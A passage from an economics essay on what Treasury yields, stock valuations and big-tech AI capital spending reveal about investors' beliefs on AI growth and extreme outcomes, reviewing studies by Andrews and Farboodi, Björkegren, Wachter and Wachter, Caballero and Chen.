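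Andrews and Farboodi expected yields to move if a model release changed investors' views about future AI. They followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They started before the release because outsiders sometimes try a model before the public does. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

Yields fell on both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS. The average fall was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it.

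Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check whether chance could have produced a fall this large. They picked 30 trading days at random, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. They repeated this 5,000 times. If releases had no effect and their timing within each year was random, the real dates should look like one more random set. For 10-year Treasuries, fewer than 1 percent of the random sets produced a result as extreme as the real dates did over 15 trading days on either side.

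Releases may come in clusters if one company hurries to answer another, which weakens this test. A second test therefore kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole history of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This breaks any real connection between yields and releases but preserves the clusters. The method needs many days of data after each release, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

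Andrews and Farboodi then judged which releases were good news about AI progress, using Metaculus forecasts of when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows how often a result at least as extreme would occur if releases had no effect, corrected for testing many bonds at once.

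| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All, shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier, random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Forecast moved earlier, shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Forecast moved later, random dates | 98% | 74% |

The fall in yields around faster-than-expected releases is therefore hard to attribute to chance over the shorter, 15-day window, but how long it lasts is less certain. The sizes of the changes suggest the same. Over 15 days, releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier by more tended to have larger falls in yields, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for 10-year TIPS (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Over 30 days the correlation drops to 0.22, which could easily be chance.

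Some other event could still explain the pattern. For example, the two models of March 2023 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But Andrews and Farboodi get similar results when they leave out any single date, and they still find falls at longer maturities when they control for economic surprises, share-price volatility and the tone of the news. However, the falls can lose statistical significance without certain pairs or trios of dates.

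### How large a change in beliefs?

To interpret such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi applied a version of the interest-rate equation to real rates for lending that starts ten years ahead. Those rates fell by 0.098 percentage points around an average release, compared with other dates. With risk aversion of 2, each point of expected growth adds two points to the rate, so the fall would mean that investors expected growth to be 0.049 points a year lower. It could instead mean that they saw a 0.098-point lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or wealth so great that assets no longer matter. A combination of the two changes is also possible.

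Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but the fall should be larger for more distant years. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this pattern, so uncertainty seems to explain little of the fall.

Long-dated ordinary Treasuries gained more than inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) of the same maturity, which a fall in extinction risk alone can't explain. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after human extinction, so a lower risk of it should raise their prices by the same percentage. Investors must also have changed their views about futures in which people survive, perhaps by expecting less inflation.

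Added together, thirty releases would reduce expected growth by 1.47 points a year, which is most of a 2 percent growth rate, or would reduce the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. The second drop is possible only if investors started with a chance of at least 2.93 percent a year, or about 59 percent over 30 years. By the interest-rate equation, that chance would add more to real yields than the 1.5 or 1.6 percent that long-term TIPS paid in November 2022, before counting impatience or growth. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

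The first version of their study, from July 2025, found similar results from fewer releases. It implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had together lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* by the economist Daniel Björkegren (2026). In the same kind of model, that corresponds to a fall of about 3 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or of 0.6 to 3 points in expected growth. The 2026 version adds the releases of 2025, which make up more than half the dates, and moves the Chinese company DeepSeek from the main sample to a secondary check. It also uses a method from Björkegren for periods when releases overlap.

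### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the 2025 study were closed, meaning people can use them only through the company that made them. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. His sample has 24 closed and 23 open models, including ones from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points from 15 trading days before the typical closed release to 15 trading days after it, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found. Yields rose by about the same amount around the typical open release. Across both groups, Björkegren found an average effect close to zero.

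This is a serious problem for the idea that investors simply react to better AI. Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved by similar amounts around releases of both. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases of more and less capable models, or between Chinese and other open models. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he also found none between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

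The rise around open releases is less certain than the difference between the two groups, because in some tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. Andrews and Farboodi ran their own check with 14 more releases from Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell when forecasts moved earlier, but the result was weaker.

If the difference is real, investors may care about who benefits from AI as much as about how good it is. A closed model makes money mainly for its owner, while an open one lets other companies build their own products, so the gains may spread more widely. Those companies might also borrow to buy computers, which would push yields up. But with fewer than 50 releases, the difference may be due to chance, because open and closed models may have happened to come out under different bond market conditions.

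### Why would better AI lower yields?

The simplest interpretation of the falls in yields is that investors became less hopeful about growth. That would be an odd response to a model that was better than expected, unless they thought AI would cost people more in lost wages than it added to output. It makes more sense that investors came to see catastrophe as less likely, since each release that does no great harm might reassure them. But neither explains why yields would rise after an open release.

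Unequal gains fit that difference better. In Maresca's 2026 model, the gains go to people who own risky assets rather than those who set the price of safe bonds, so good news about AI can lower bond yields. AI may also raise demand for safe assets by making rich people richer, because they save much of the gain, as in Ricardo Caballero's model.

Both of these explanations require AI news to make some investors richer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, or in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia around releases. This is evidence against both explanations, but not strong evidence, because share prices vary much more than bond yields, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares during the period.

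Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron (2026) propose a different explanation, in which AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so lenders would worry less about repayment and accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should fall after good AI news. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year Treasury yields did fall.

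They also looked at the extra yield that companies pay over the government. If good AI news made government debt safer but not company debt, this gap should widen. It narrowed slightly instead, and it widened after disappointing releases. But AI can also change the risk of lending to companies, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Investors may also fear a formal default less than they fear that the government will let inflation erode its debts, which default insurance wouldn't cover. Ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, which is consistent with a decline in this fear of inflation.

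None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after faster-than-expected releases but didn't rise after slower ones. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases weren't bad news. On a second Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the faster releases and by 0.5 points around the slower ones. The evidence is thin, because that forecast was above 95 percent by late 2023 and hardly moved afterward.

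I would give unequal gains the most weight at present.

### How yields can rise while releases push them down

The 30-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent in November 2022 to 2.6 percent in December 2025, even though yields fell on average around releases of closed models in that period. Both can happen because deficits, inflation and central banks affect yields every day. AI can also raise yields between releases, when companies sell bonds to pay for data centres. A new model might lower yields for a few weeks by changing who investors expect to get rich, while the construction that follows slowly raises them.

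The sizes are harder to reconcile. If 30 releases lowered long-term real rates by 2.9 points in total, everything else must have raised them by almost 4 points. Adding up the effects probably exaggerates the total. Windows of 30 trading days on either side of 30 releases add up to 1,830 days, but the period had only about 800 trading days, so most days belong to several windows. Andrews and Farboodi divide each day's movement among the releases by assuming that their effects add together, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Some of the falls may also reverse after six weeks, and open releases may cancel out others.

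The sample also ends in December 2025, before real yields jumped in the summer of 2026. So it can't show whether investors still react to new models the same way now that AI companies borrow twice as much.

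## What growth do share prices and AI investment imply?

Five American technology companies plan to invest about $755 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips for AI. If that spending pays off, US output will be about 5 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI, which is far less than growth of 30 percent a year would produce. Share prices are harder to interpret. They are near record highs relative to dividends, which could mean either that investors expect fast growth or that they will accept low returns.

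### Why faster growth need not raise share prices

Suppose a share will pay a dividend $D$ next year, the dividend then grows at a rate $g$ forever, and investors require a return $r$ on shares (all after inflation). The share is worth the sum of its discounted dividends:

$$P = \frac{D}{1+r} + \frac{D(1+g)}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{D(1+g)^2}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{D}{r-g}$$

Dividing by $D$ gives the constant-growth formula for the price-dividend ratio:

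$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g}$$

If investors require a 7 percent annual return and dividends grow by 3 percent a year, a share costs 25 times its dividend. If expected growth rises to 5 percent and nothing else changes, the price doubles to 50 times the dividend. But if the required return also rises by two percentage points, the price doesn't change.

The required return is the real interest rate plus the equity premium, and faster growth can raise both. By the interest-rate equation, each point of expected growth adds $\gamma$ points to the real rate. If dividends grow as fast as people's consumption, then

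$$r - g = \rho + \text{equity premium} + (\gamma - 1)g$$

The table shows the price-dividend ratio when impatience $\rho$ is 1 percent, the equity premium is 3 percent and everyone is certain about growth.

| Growth per year | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| 5% | 67 | 25 | 11 |
| 7% | 200 | 25 | 9 |
| 30% | no finite price | 25 | 3 |

If $\gamma$ is 2, news of explosive growth would make share prices crash, because people who expect to be rich would sell shares to spend more now, but if $\gamma$ is 0.5, the same news would send prices up without limit. We therefore can't infer how much growth investors expect from the level of the stock market unless we know how growth affects the return they require.

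The price of one company's shares relative to the rest of the market is more informative. The interest rate depends on growth in the whole economy, so a company whose profits will grow faster than the economy becomes more valuable relative to other companies. But a high relative price shows that investors expect the company to earn a lot, which is a different thing from expecting the economy to grow fast. (Some may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI.)

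### What listed shares leave out

Several of the companies closest to advanced AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have been private for most of the boom. Stock market investors could own them only indirectly, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI. A breakthrough that made a private AI company enormously valuable might barely raise a share index, or might lower it if the company took business from listed software companies.

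Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers. Suppose an AI model can do $100,000 of legal work for $1,000 of computing. If only one company has such a model, it can charge nearly $100,000. If five companies have equally good models, the price will fall towards $1,000, and law firms or their clients will keep the difference. The economy gains about the same amount either way, but competition cuts the AI companies' profit from nearly $99,000 to almost nothing.

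Share prices also exclude the profits of new companies, because today's shareholders don't own those companies. If the economy grows by 5 percent a year but new companies take 2 percent of existing companies' business each year, existing companies' profits grow by only about 3 percent a year.

Share prices can also rise without extra growth. If AI let companies replace workers and profits rose from 10 to 20 percent of GDP, shares could double in value while output stayed the same.

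### Valuations in late 2026

Besides the price-dividend ratio, investors often use the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), developed by the economist Robert Shiller. It divides share prices by average profits over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation, so that one very good or bad year doesn't distort it. The table compares the S&P 500 with the peaks before two crashes. The 1929 figures and the price-dividend ratio for 2000 are approximate values from Shiller's historical data.

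| | Price-dividend ratio | CAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1929, before the crash | about 33 | about 33 |
| Dot-com boom | about 90 (2000) | 44.2 (late 1999) |
| 2026 | 94 (May) | 40.3 (September) |

EMARKETER's *The S&P 500's AI-Driven Market Valuations Exceed 1929 Pre-Crash Levels* (2026) made the same comparison with July data. AI shares have fallen since September, most sharply in the November sell-off, but the Bank of England still judged valuations high at the end of November in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

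CAPE exaggerates how expensive shares are when profits have grown quickly. If profits had grown by 7 percent a year over the past decade, a CAPE of 40 would mean shares cost about 30 times the latest year's profits. The price-dividend ratio is biased because companies now return much of their cash by buying back their own shares, which they rarely did in 1929.

Under the constant-growth formula, a price of 94 times dividends means that $r - g$ is only about 1 percent, so either $g$ is high or $r$ is low. In *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, Leger (2026) takes the second view, using a CAPE-based model that predicts the S&P 500 will return just 1.3 percent a year over the next 16 years, before adjusting for inflation. Long-term TIPS pay almost 3 percent on top of inflation, so anyone who believed this forecast would expect to earn much more from these bonds. Leger adds that valuations are a poor guide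 to returns over the next one to five years, so a high CAPE doesn't mean that a crash is near.

### From $155 billion to $755 billion

Investment may be better evidence than share prices, because a company that builds a data centre loses money if customers don't come. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, the finance professor Jessica Wachter and the investor Jonathan Wachter use this idea to work out how much more productive AI must become to justify companies' spending.

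They add up the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | Capital expenditure | Relative to US GDP | Relative to US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | | |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
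| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The 2026 forecast is well above the late-1990s peak in telecommunications investment, which was about 1.5 percent of GDP. The percentages are rough because they include spending outside the United States and on things like Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 figures come mostly from the companies' own forecasts up to the spring. None had given a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's investment from signed contracts and similar commitments. For instance, the leases that Microsoft had signed but not yet begun rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026.

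### How the spending implies a 2.7-fold boom

Wachter and Wachter first estimate how much AI capital the companies already had. They assume that a quarter of it wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced these losses, the companies owned four times that amount, or $620 billion.

Next they assume that companies keep investing until the last dollar just pays for itself. They put the required return at 15 percent a year and the loss to wear at 25 percent, so each extra dollar of capital must earn at least 40 cents a year. If AI becomes $B$ times as productive, companies can own $B$ times as much capital before the earnings on the last dollar fall to 40 cents. The factor by which the capital stock grows therefore equals $B$, and the required return cancels out as long as it doesn't change.

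From 2024 to 2027 the five companies are due to spend $2,452 billion in total. In the model, they raise their capital from 620 to $620B$ in the first year while also replacing the old equipment that wears out, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

$$2{,}452 = 620\left[0.25 + (B-1) + 3 \times 0.25B\right]$$

Solving this gives $B = 2.69$, which is the 2.7-fold productivity boom. The capital stock rises to $1,667 billion, and the income it has to earn rises from about $250 billion to $670 billion a year.

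The result doesn't depend heavily on any single input. The boom would be 2.2-fold if 15 percent of the capital wore out each year and 3-fold if 35 percent did. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, it would be 2.4-fold. The timing of the expansion matters more. The formula puts it in 2024, but most of the spending comes later, so less of the new equipment has had time to wear out. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate that putting the expansion at the end would raise the boom to between 3.4-fold and 5-fold.

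The boom would raise GDP by much less than it raises the AI sector's output, because the sector is small. In the model, it produced 3.1 percent of GDP before the boom. If its output grew 2.7-fold, GDP would rise by about 5 percent. Even a 5-fold increase would raise GDP by only about 12 percent, or 1.7 percent a year over seven years.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that two more booms of the same size could follow, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a probability of 50 percent. They call the three resulting scenarios moderate, transformative and singularity.

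| | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further booms | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Total rise in AI-sector productivity | 2.7-fold | 7.2-fold | 19.5-fold |
| AI sector's share of output | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Extra GDP by 2030 | 5.4% | 19.7% | 58.2% |
| Extra growth per year, compounded over seven years | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| Yearly AI investment afterwards | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |

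The paper's introduction gives the extra growth in the singularity scenario as "approximately 40 percentage points", but the abstract, the detailed results and the conclusion all give about 58. The higher figure also fits the 39 percent share of output that the AI sector reaches, so the 40 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

The investment data support only the first boom. The further booms are an assumption, and Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty. Weighted by probability, the scenarios add about 26 percent to GDP by 2030, but four fifths of that comes from the assumed booms.

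In the singularity scenario, the economy would grow by about 9 percent a year, including ordinary growth of 2 to 3 percent. That isn't explosive growth, and it is slower than China's growth over three decades. It also falls short of what some company leaders predict. Wachter and Wachter translate Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what the AI sector would produce after the first boom, and reaching it would take three more booms. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years, which would also require faster growth than in the singularity scenario.

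The companies may be spending less than the boldest forecasts would justify because they don't believe those forecasts. But shortages of chips and electricity may also be limiting their spending, so the gap is only modest evidence about what they believe.

### Why the equity premium could rise

Wachter and Wachter also ask what a continuing chance of booms, set at 4 percent a year, would do to interest rates and share returns. With risk aversion of 3, they find:

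| | Safe real interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| AI sector stays at 8% of output | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| AI sector stays at 39% of output | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI sector is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In the paper's headline result, the safe rate rises by half a percentage point and the equity premium by 3 points. This result comes from the last row, where AI has already taken over the economy. If the AI sector stays at the size it reaches in the moderate scenario, the premium hardly changes.

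The chance of a boom raises the premium because shares would pay most when people are rich and value an extra dollar least. Precautionary saving keeps the rise in the safe rate much smaller. Government bond yields might rise even less than the safe rate, since faster growth would make public debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase for the United States.

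The evidence so far doesn't show a higher equity premium. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) estimated in May that the premium was low. But that estimate compares companies' expected profits over the next year with their share prices and real bond yields. If investors expect profits to grow quickly after that, shares will look expensive by this measure and the estimate will be too low.

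### Are the companies overinvesting?

The calculation shows what managers believe, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept this and call the boom they infer an upper bound on the true gain in productivity. They write that if the boom doesn't come, the spending will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

Companies could also spend too much without being wrong about the technology. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may build for the share it hopes to win. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve 30 percent of the market, they will have built for 150 percent of it, and a third of the capacity will be idle. A third less capital would have been enough, so the justified boom is about 1.8-fold and adds 2.5 points to GDP instead of 5.

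To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom ranges from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so the overall result doesn't come from one company's reckless spending. But this doesn't rule out a race between the companies. Oracle started with much less capital than the others and may be planning to take their customers, which would justify a sixfold expansion without a sixfold gain in productivity.

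Estimates of the boom based on spending could also be too low, because cautious managers might invest too little and companies with market power might hold back to keep prices high.

### Do share prices imply growth of 7 percent?

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. They add a 5 percent equity premium to the 2.7 percent yield on 30-year TIPS and round the required return up to 8 percent. Subtracting the 1.06 percent dividend yield leaves long-run growth of about 7 percent a year. A 2.7-fold boom raises AI productivity by 169 percent, so the annual probability of a boom must be about 4 percent to produce average growth of 7 percent ($0.04 \times 1.69 = 0.068$).

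This is the weakest step in the paper for several reasons, the first being that it leaves out share buybacks. When a company buys back 2 percent of its shares each year, the dividend on each remaining share can grow 2 percent faster than the company's total payments to shareholders. Wachter and Wachter want to estimate the growth of total payments, so they should add buybacks to the dividend yield before subtracting it from the required return. If buybacks, minus new shares issued, equal 1.5 percent of the market's value a year, the growth estimate falls to 5.1 percent (without rounding the required return).

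They also attribute all of this growth to AI booms, even though the S&P 500 includes banks, supermarkets and drug companies, and dividends grew long before AI. If 2 of the 5.1 points are ordinary growth, AI accounts for only 3.1 points and the yearly chance of a boom is less than 2 percent.

Each percentage point taken off the equity premium also lowers the implied growth rate by a point. With a premium of 3 percent instead of 5, the original calculation would give growth of less than 5 percent before any other correction. The paper's own model doesn't support a 5 percent premium, since it produces 0.39 percent without AI and at most 3.5 percent with AI at the same risk aversion. In that model, the whole market is always worth 49.5 times yearly consumption, whether or not AI booms are possible, because higher required returns exactly cancel out faster growth. If that were true of the real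 stock market, we could learn nothing about growth from its valuation.

In 2000, the method would have greatly overestimated growth. The dividend yield was about 1.1 percent and long-term TIPS paid about 4 percent, so the method would have predicted growth of about 8 percent a year. The American economy grew by about 2 percent a year over the next two decades.

Finally, the 7 percent would apply to the whole economy only in the distant future. If the AI sector makes up 8 percent of output and grows by 7 percent a year, it adds about half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, or about 1 percent a year. The typical result is lower because a few simulations with many booms pull up the average, while 44 percent of the simulations have no boom in the 20 years after 2030.

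### Can prices rise and fall without anyone making a mistake?

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, argue that share prices can boom and crash even when investors are rational and the technology succeeds. If they are right, a crash in AI shares would not by itself show that investors had been foolish or that AI had failed.

In their model, a few companies try out a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it will be. Early on, the risk matters little to most people, because they can carry on as before if the technology fails. Good results push up the new companies' share prices, but also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, and then everyone's wealth will depend on how well it works. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other shares, so they demand a higher return.

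Under the constant-growth formula, good news about growth could then lower share prices. If expected dividend growth rises from 4 to 5 percent while the required return rises from 8 to 10 percent, the price-dividend ratio falls from 25 to 20.

Investors in the model don't expect the fall. Most new technologies never spread across the economy, and investors earn a fair return on average. The pattern of boom and crash appears only afterwards, when historians pick out the technologies that succeeded.

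Pástor and Veronesi find this pattern in two American cases. The volatility of technology shares tripled between 1997 and 2002, when their prices reached their low, and US productivity growth then sped up sharply. Railway shares fell further than other shares up to and during 1857, around when it became clear that railways would spread across the country.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the crash depends on the unrealistic assumption that the economy decides whether to adopt the technology on one fixed date and never gets another chance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", so risk jumps and prices fall. If people can adopt the technology whenever they like, the risk builds up gradually and share prices keep rising. Pástor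 and Veronesi had reported very similar results for the fixed-date and flexible versions, but for the flexible one they showed only the ratio of share prices to the companies' capital, which can fall while share prices rise.

The dot-com data also fit the theory poorly. Prices should have fallen while profits were still improving, but Gutierrez and Ready find that prices and profits collapsed together. AI companies' profitability and share prices both rose from October 2022 to December 2025. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if AI shares crash, the spread of AI through the economy is unlikely to be the reason.

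Their criticism is convincing, but it applies only to the crash. Uncertainty about a new technology can still justify high prices before anyone knows how it will turn out. If investors require a return of 8 percent a year and dividends are certain to grow by 4 percent a year, a share is worth 25 times its dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 6 percent, the share is worth 33 times its dividend, because faster growth would raise its value more than slower growth would lower it. Inferring a single growth rate from that price would therefore overstate expected growth, giving 5 percent when the average is 4.

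### When high prices finance the capital

Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that share prices can change the economy's prospects as well as react to them, because companies with highly valued shares invest more.

In Caballero's model, AI capital does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. They save more as they get richer, which lowers interest rates and makes it cheaper to maintain a large stock of capital. The economy can therefore settle either with little AI capital and interest rates too high to justify more, or with a lot of AI capital and enough saving by its owners to keep rates low and sustain it. It keeps building toward the high-capital state if its stock of AI capital is above a threshold between the two, and slides back to the low-capital state otherwise.

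An economy that starts in the low state won't cross the threshold if investors value capital correctly. It can cross if they are too optimistic for a while. Suppose they believe that AI capital earns an extra return $x$ each year that doesn't really exist. Share prices rise and companies build more. As the extra return fails to appear, the belief fades:

$$x_t = \frac{x_0}{1 + h_0 t}$$

Here $h_0$ is how quickly investors learn at the start. If they begin by expecting an extra 6 percent a year and $h_0$ is 0.5, they still expect an extra 3 percent after two years and 2 percent after four. The optimism needed to keep the economy on course also shrinks, because more capital is in place.

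If the economy passes the threshold in time, share prices fall but the capital remains. Workers earn higher wages than before but a smaller share of total income. If investors learn too quickly, companies stop building and the economy returns to the low state. People who bought shares at the peak lose in both cases, because a high share price relative to the cost of the equipment is always temporary in this model.

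This is a good reason not to treat "bubble" and "real technology" as opposites. But Caballero describes the figures in the paper as illustrative, so they don't show whether the threshold exists or where it is. Even in the successful outcome, the economy reaches a higher level of output, but growth does not keep accelerating after that.

### Railways, fibre-optic cables and chips

Railways and the internet both transformed the economy, but many of their investors lost money. Pástor and Veronesi quote figures from *The Economist* that show how common such losses are. American share prices fell by 70 percent in real terms between their 1901 peak and 1920. They fell by 80 percent in the three years after 1929, even though electricity and cars, which had helped drive the boom, went on to change nearly every household.

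In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Two of the largest builders, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Demand eventually grew, but too late for many of the original investors, and later companies used the cables to build their businesses.

American railways took much longer to overshoot. According to Wachter and Wachter, the network grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916. By 2020 about 63 percent of the peak mileage was gone, mainly because of competition from cars and motorways. They see this as evidence that an investment boom can leave surplus capacity decades later without having been a mistake. The railways also show that one of the largest investment booms in history was compatible with growth that we would now consider ordinary. Income per person rose 2.8-fold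 between 1850 and 1910, or 1.7 percent a year.

Losses on AI shares would be weak evidence that AI had failed, but they could still slow its progress, especially because companies are borrowing so much. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest data-centre companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026), named after a warning by the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, puts AI debt issued by the start of October at about $450 billion. If the borrowers can't repay, lenders who never bought AI shares will lose money too.

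An AI crash would also leave less behind than the railway and telecoms crashes did. Track and fibre last for decades, whereas Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital depreciates by a quarter each year. By their figures, more than half of the spending from 2024 to 2027 replaces old equipment. If companies stopped investing, less than a third of the capital would be left after four years at that rate, although buildings and power connections would last longer than chips.

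## How do small chances of extreme outcomes affect prices?

Suppose a share in an AI company will pay $1 next year in ordinary times and $20 if an AI boom arrives, and the chance of a boom is 5 percent. The expected payoff is $1.95, and just over half of it comes from the boom. Anyone who pays $1.95 has a 95 percent chance of losing about half the money. If investors made the same bet every year, they would have a 60 percent chance of going ten years without a boom. After ten such years, many people would call the shares a bubble, even if the price had been fair every year.

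The expected payoff is only a starting point, because an extra dollar is worth more in some futures than in others. As in the interest-rate equation, let its value be proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = 2$. Ignore impatience, and suppose the buyer's consumption stays the same in ordinary times. The fair price is then

$$P = 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 20 \times \left(\frac{C_{\text{boom}}}{C_{\text{now}}}\right)^{-2}$$

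| Buyer's consumption in the boom | Value of an extra dollar | Fair price of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Five times higher | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.95 |
| A quarter lower | 1.78 | 2.73 |

With no chance of a boom, the share would be worth $1. The chance of a twentyfold payment in a boom makes it worth slightly less than that to a buyer who would become five times richer in the boom. A buyer who expects to lose their job in the boom will pay $2.73, even though they would lose 29 percent on average, much as people who insure their houses expect to pay in more than they get back.

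All three buyers agree on the odds of a boom, but an observer who sees only the price can't work out those odds without knowing how a boom would change the consumption of the people who set the price. A price of $1.95 implies a 5 percent chance of a boom if their consumption would stay the same, but only a 2.7 percent chance if it would fall by a quarter.

### AI shares as insurance

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) applies this idea to the high prices of AI shares. Investors may pay extra for these shares because they would pay off just when AI takes away the investors' other income.

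In Chen's model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that has a small chance of happening each year. It raises the economy's total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor's consumption falls by a quarter ($1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$). The gains go to founders, early backers and other owners of private AI companies, whose shares the investor can't buy. The model's markets are therefore incomplete, meaning that people can't trade or insure some risks.

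Listed AI companies are the best substitute available. In a singularity, their dividends grow to 3.2 times their earlier level while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth, which raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15 to 32 percent. Chen sets ordinary growth at 2 percent a year, impatience at about 4 percent and risk aversion at 4. With these values, an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to the investor after a singularity as before it.

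The table shows the resulting price-dividend ratios, first when a singularity never causes extinction and then when a fifth of singularities do.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio | AI shares, 20% extinction | Other shares, 20% extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
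| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity, or 26 percent over 30 years, makes AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. Other shares would cost 9.5 times their dividends if a singularity were impossible. They cost more than that because they too pay somewhat more when the investor is poorer.

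The paper also gives a simple formula for the price-dividend ratio, but it is badly wrong for AI shares at these probabilities:

$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{A}{1-A}, \qquad A = \beta(1+g)^{1-\gamma}\left[(1-p) + p(1-\xi)\,0.75^{-\gamma}\,\Gamma\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is 0.96, $g$ is ordinary growth, $p$ is the yearly chance of a singularity, $\xi$ is the share of singularities that cause extinction and $\Gamma$ is the factor by which a singularity raises dividends. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent and none cause extinction, the formula gives about 76 for AI shares and 13 for other shares, a ratio of almost six to one.

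The formula assumes that every later singularity would raise AI dividends 3.2-fold again. That can't happen, because AI companies can't pay more than 100 percent of all dividends. They pay 15 percent at first, 32 percent after one singularity, 46 percent after two and 56 percent after three, so the second singularity raises AI dividends only 2.1-fold. After the first singularity, AI shares are less useful as insurance and their price-dividend ratio falls from 26.5 to about 19, whereas the formula keeps it at 76 forever. Because $A$ is so close to 1 in this case (0.987), a small error in it changes the ratio enormously. The formula is exact for other shares, whose dividends rise by the same factor every time.

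### Who needs the insurance?

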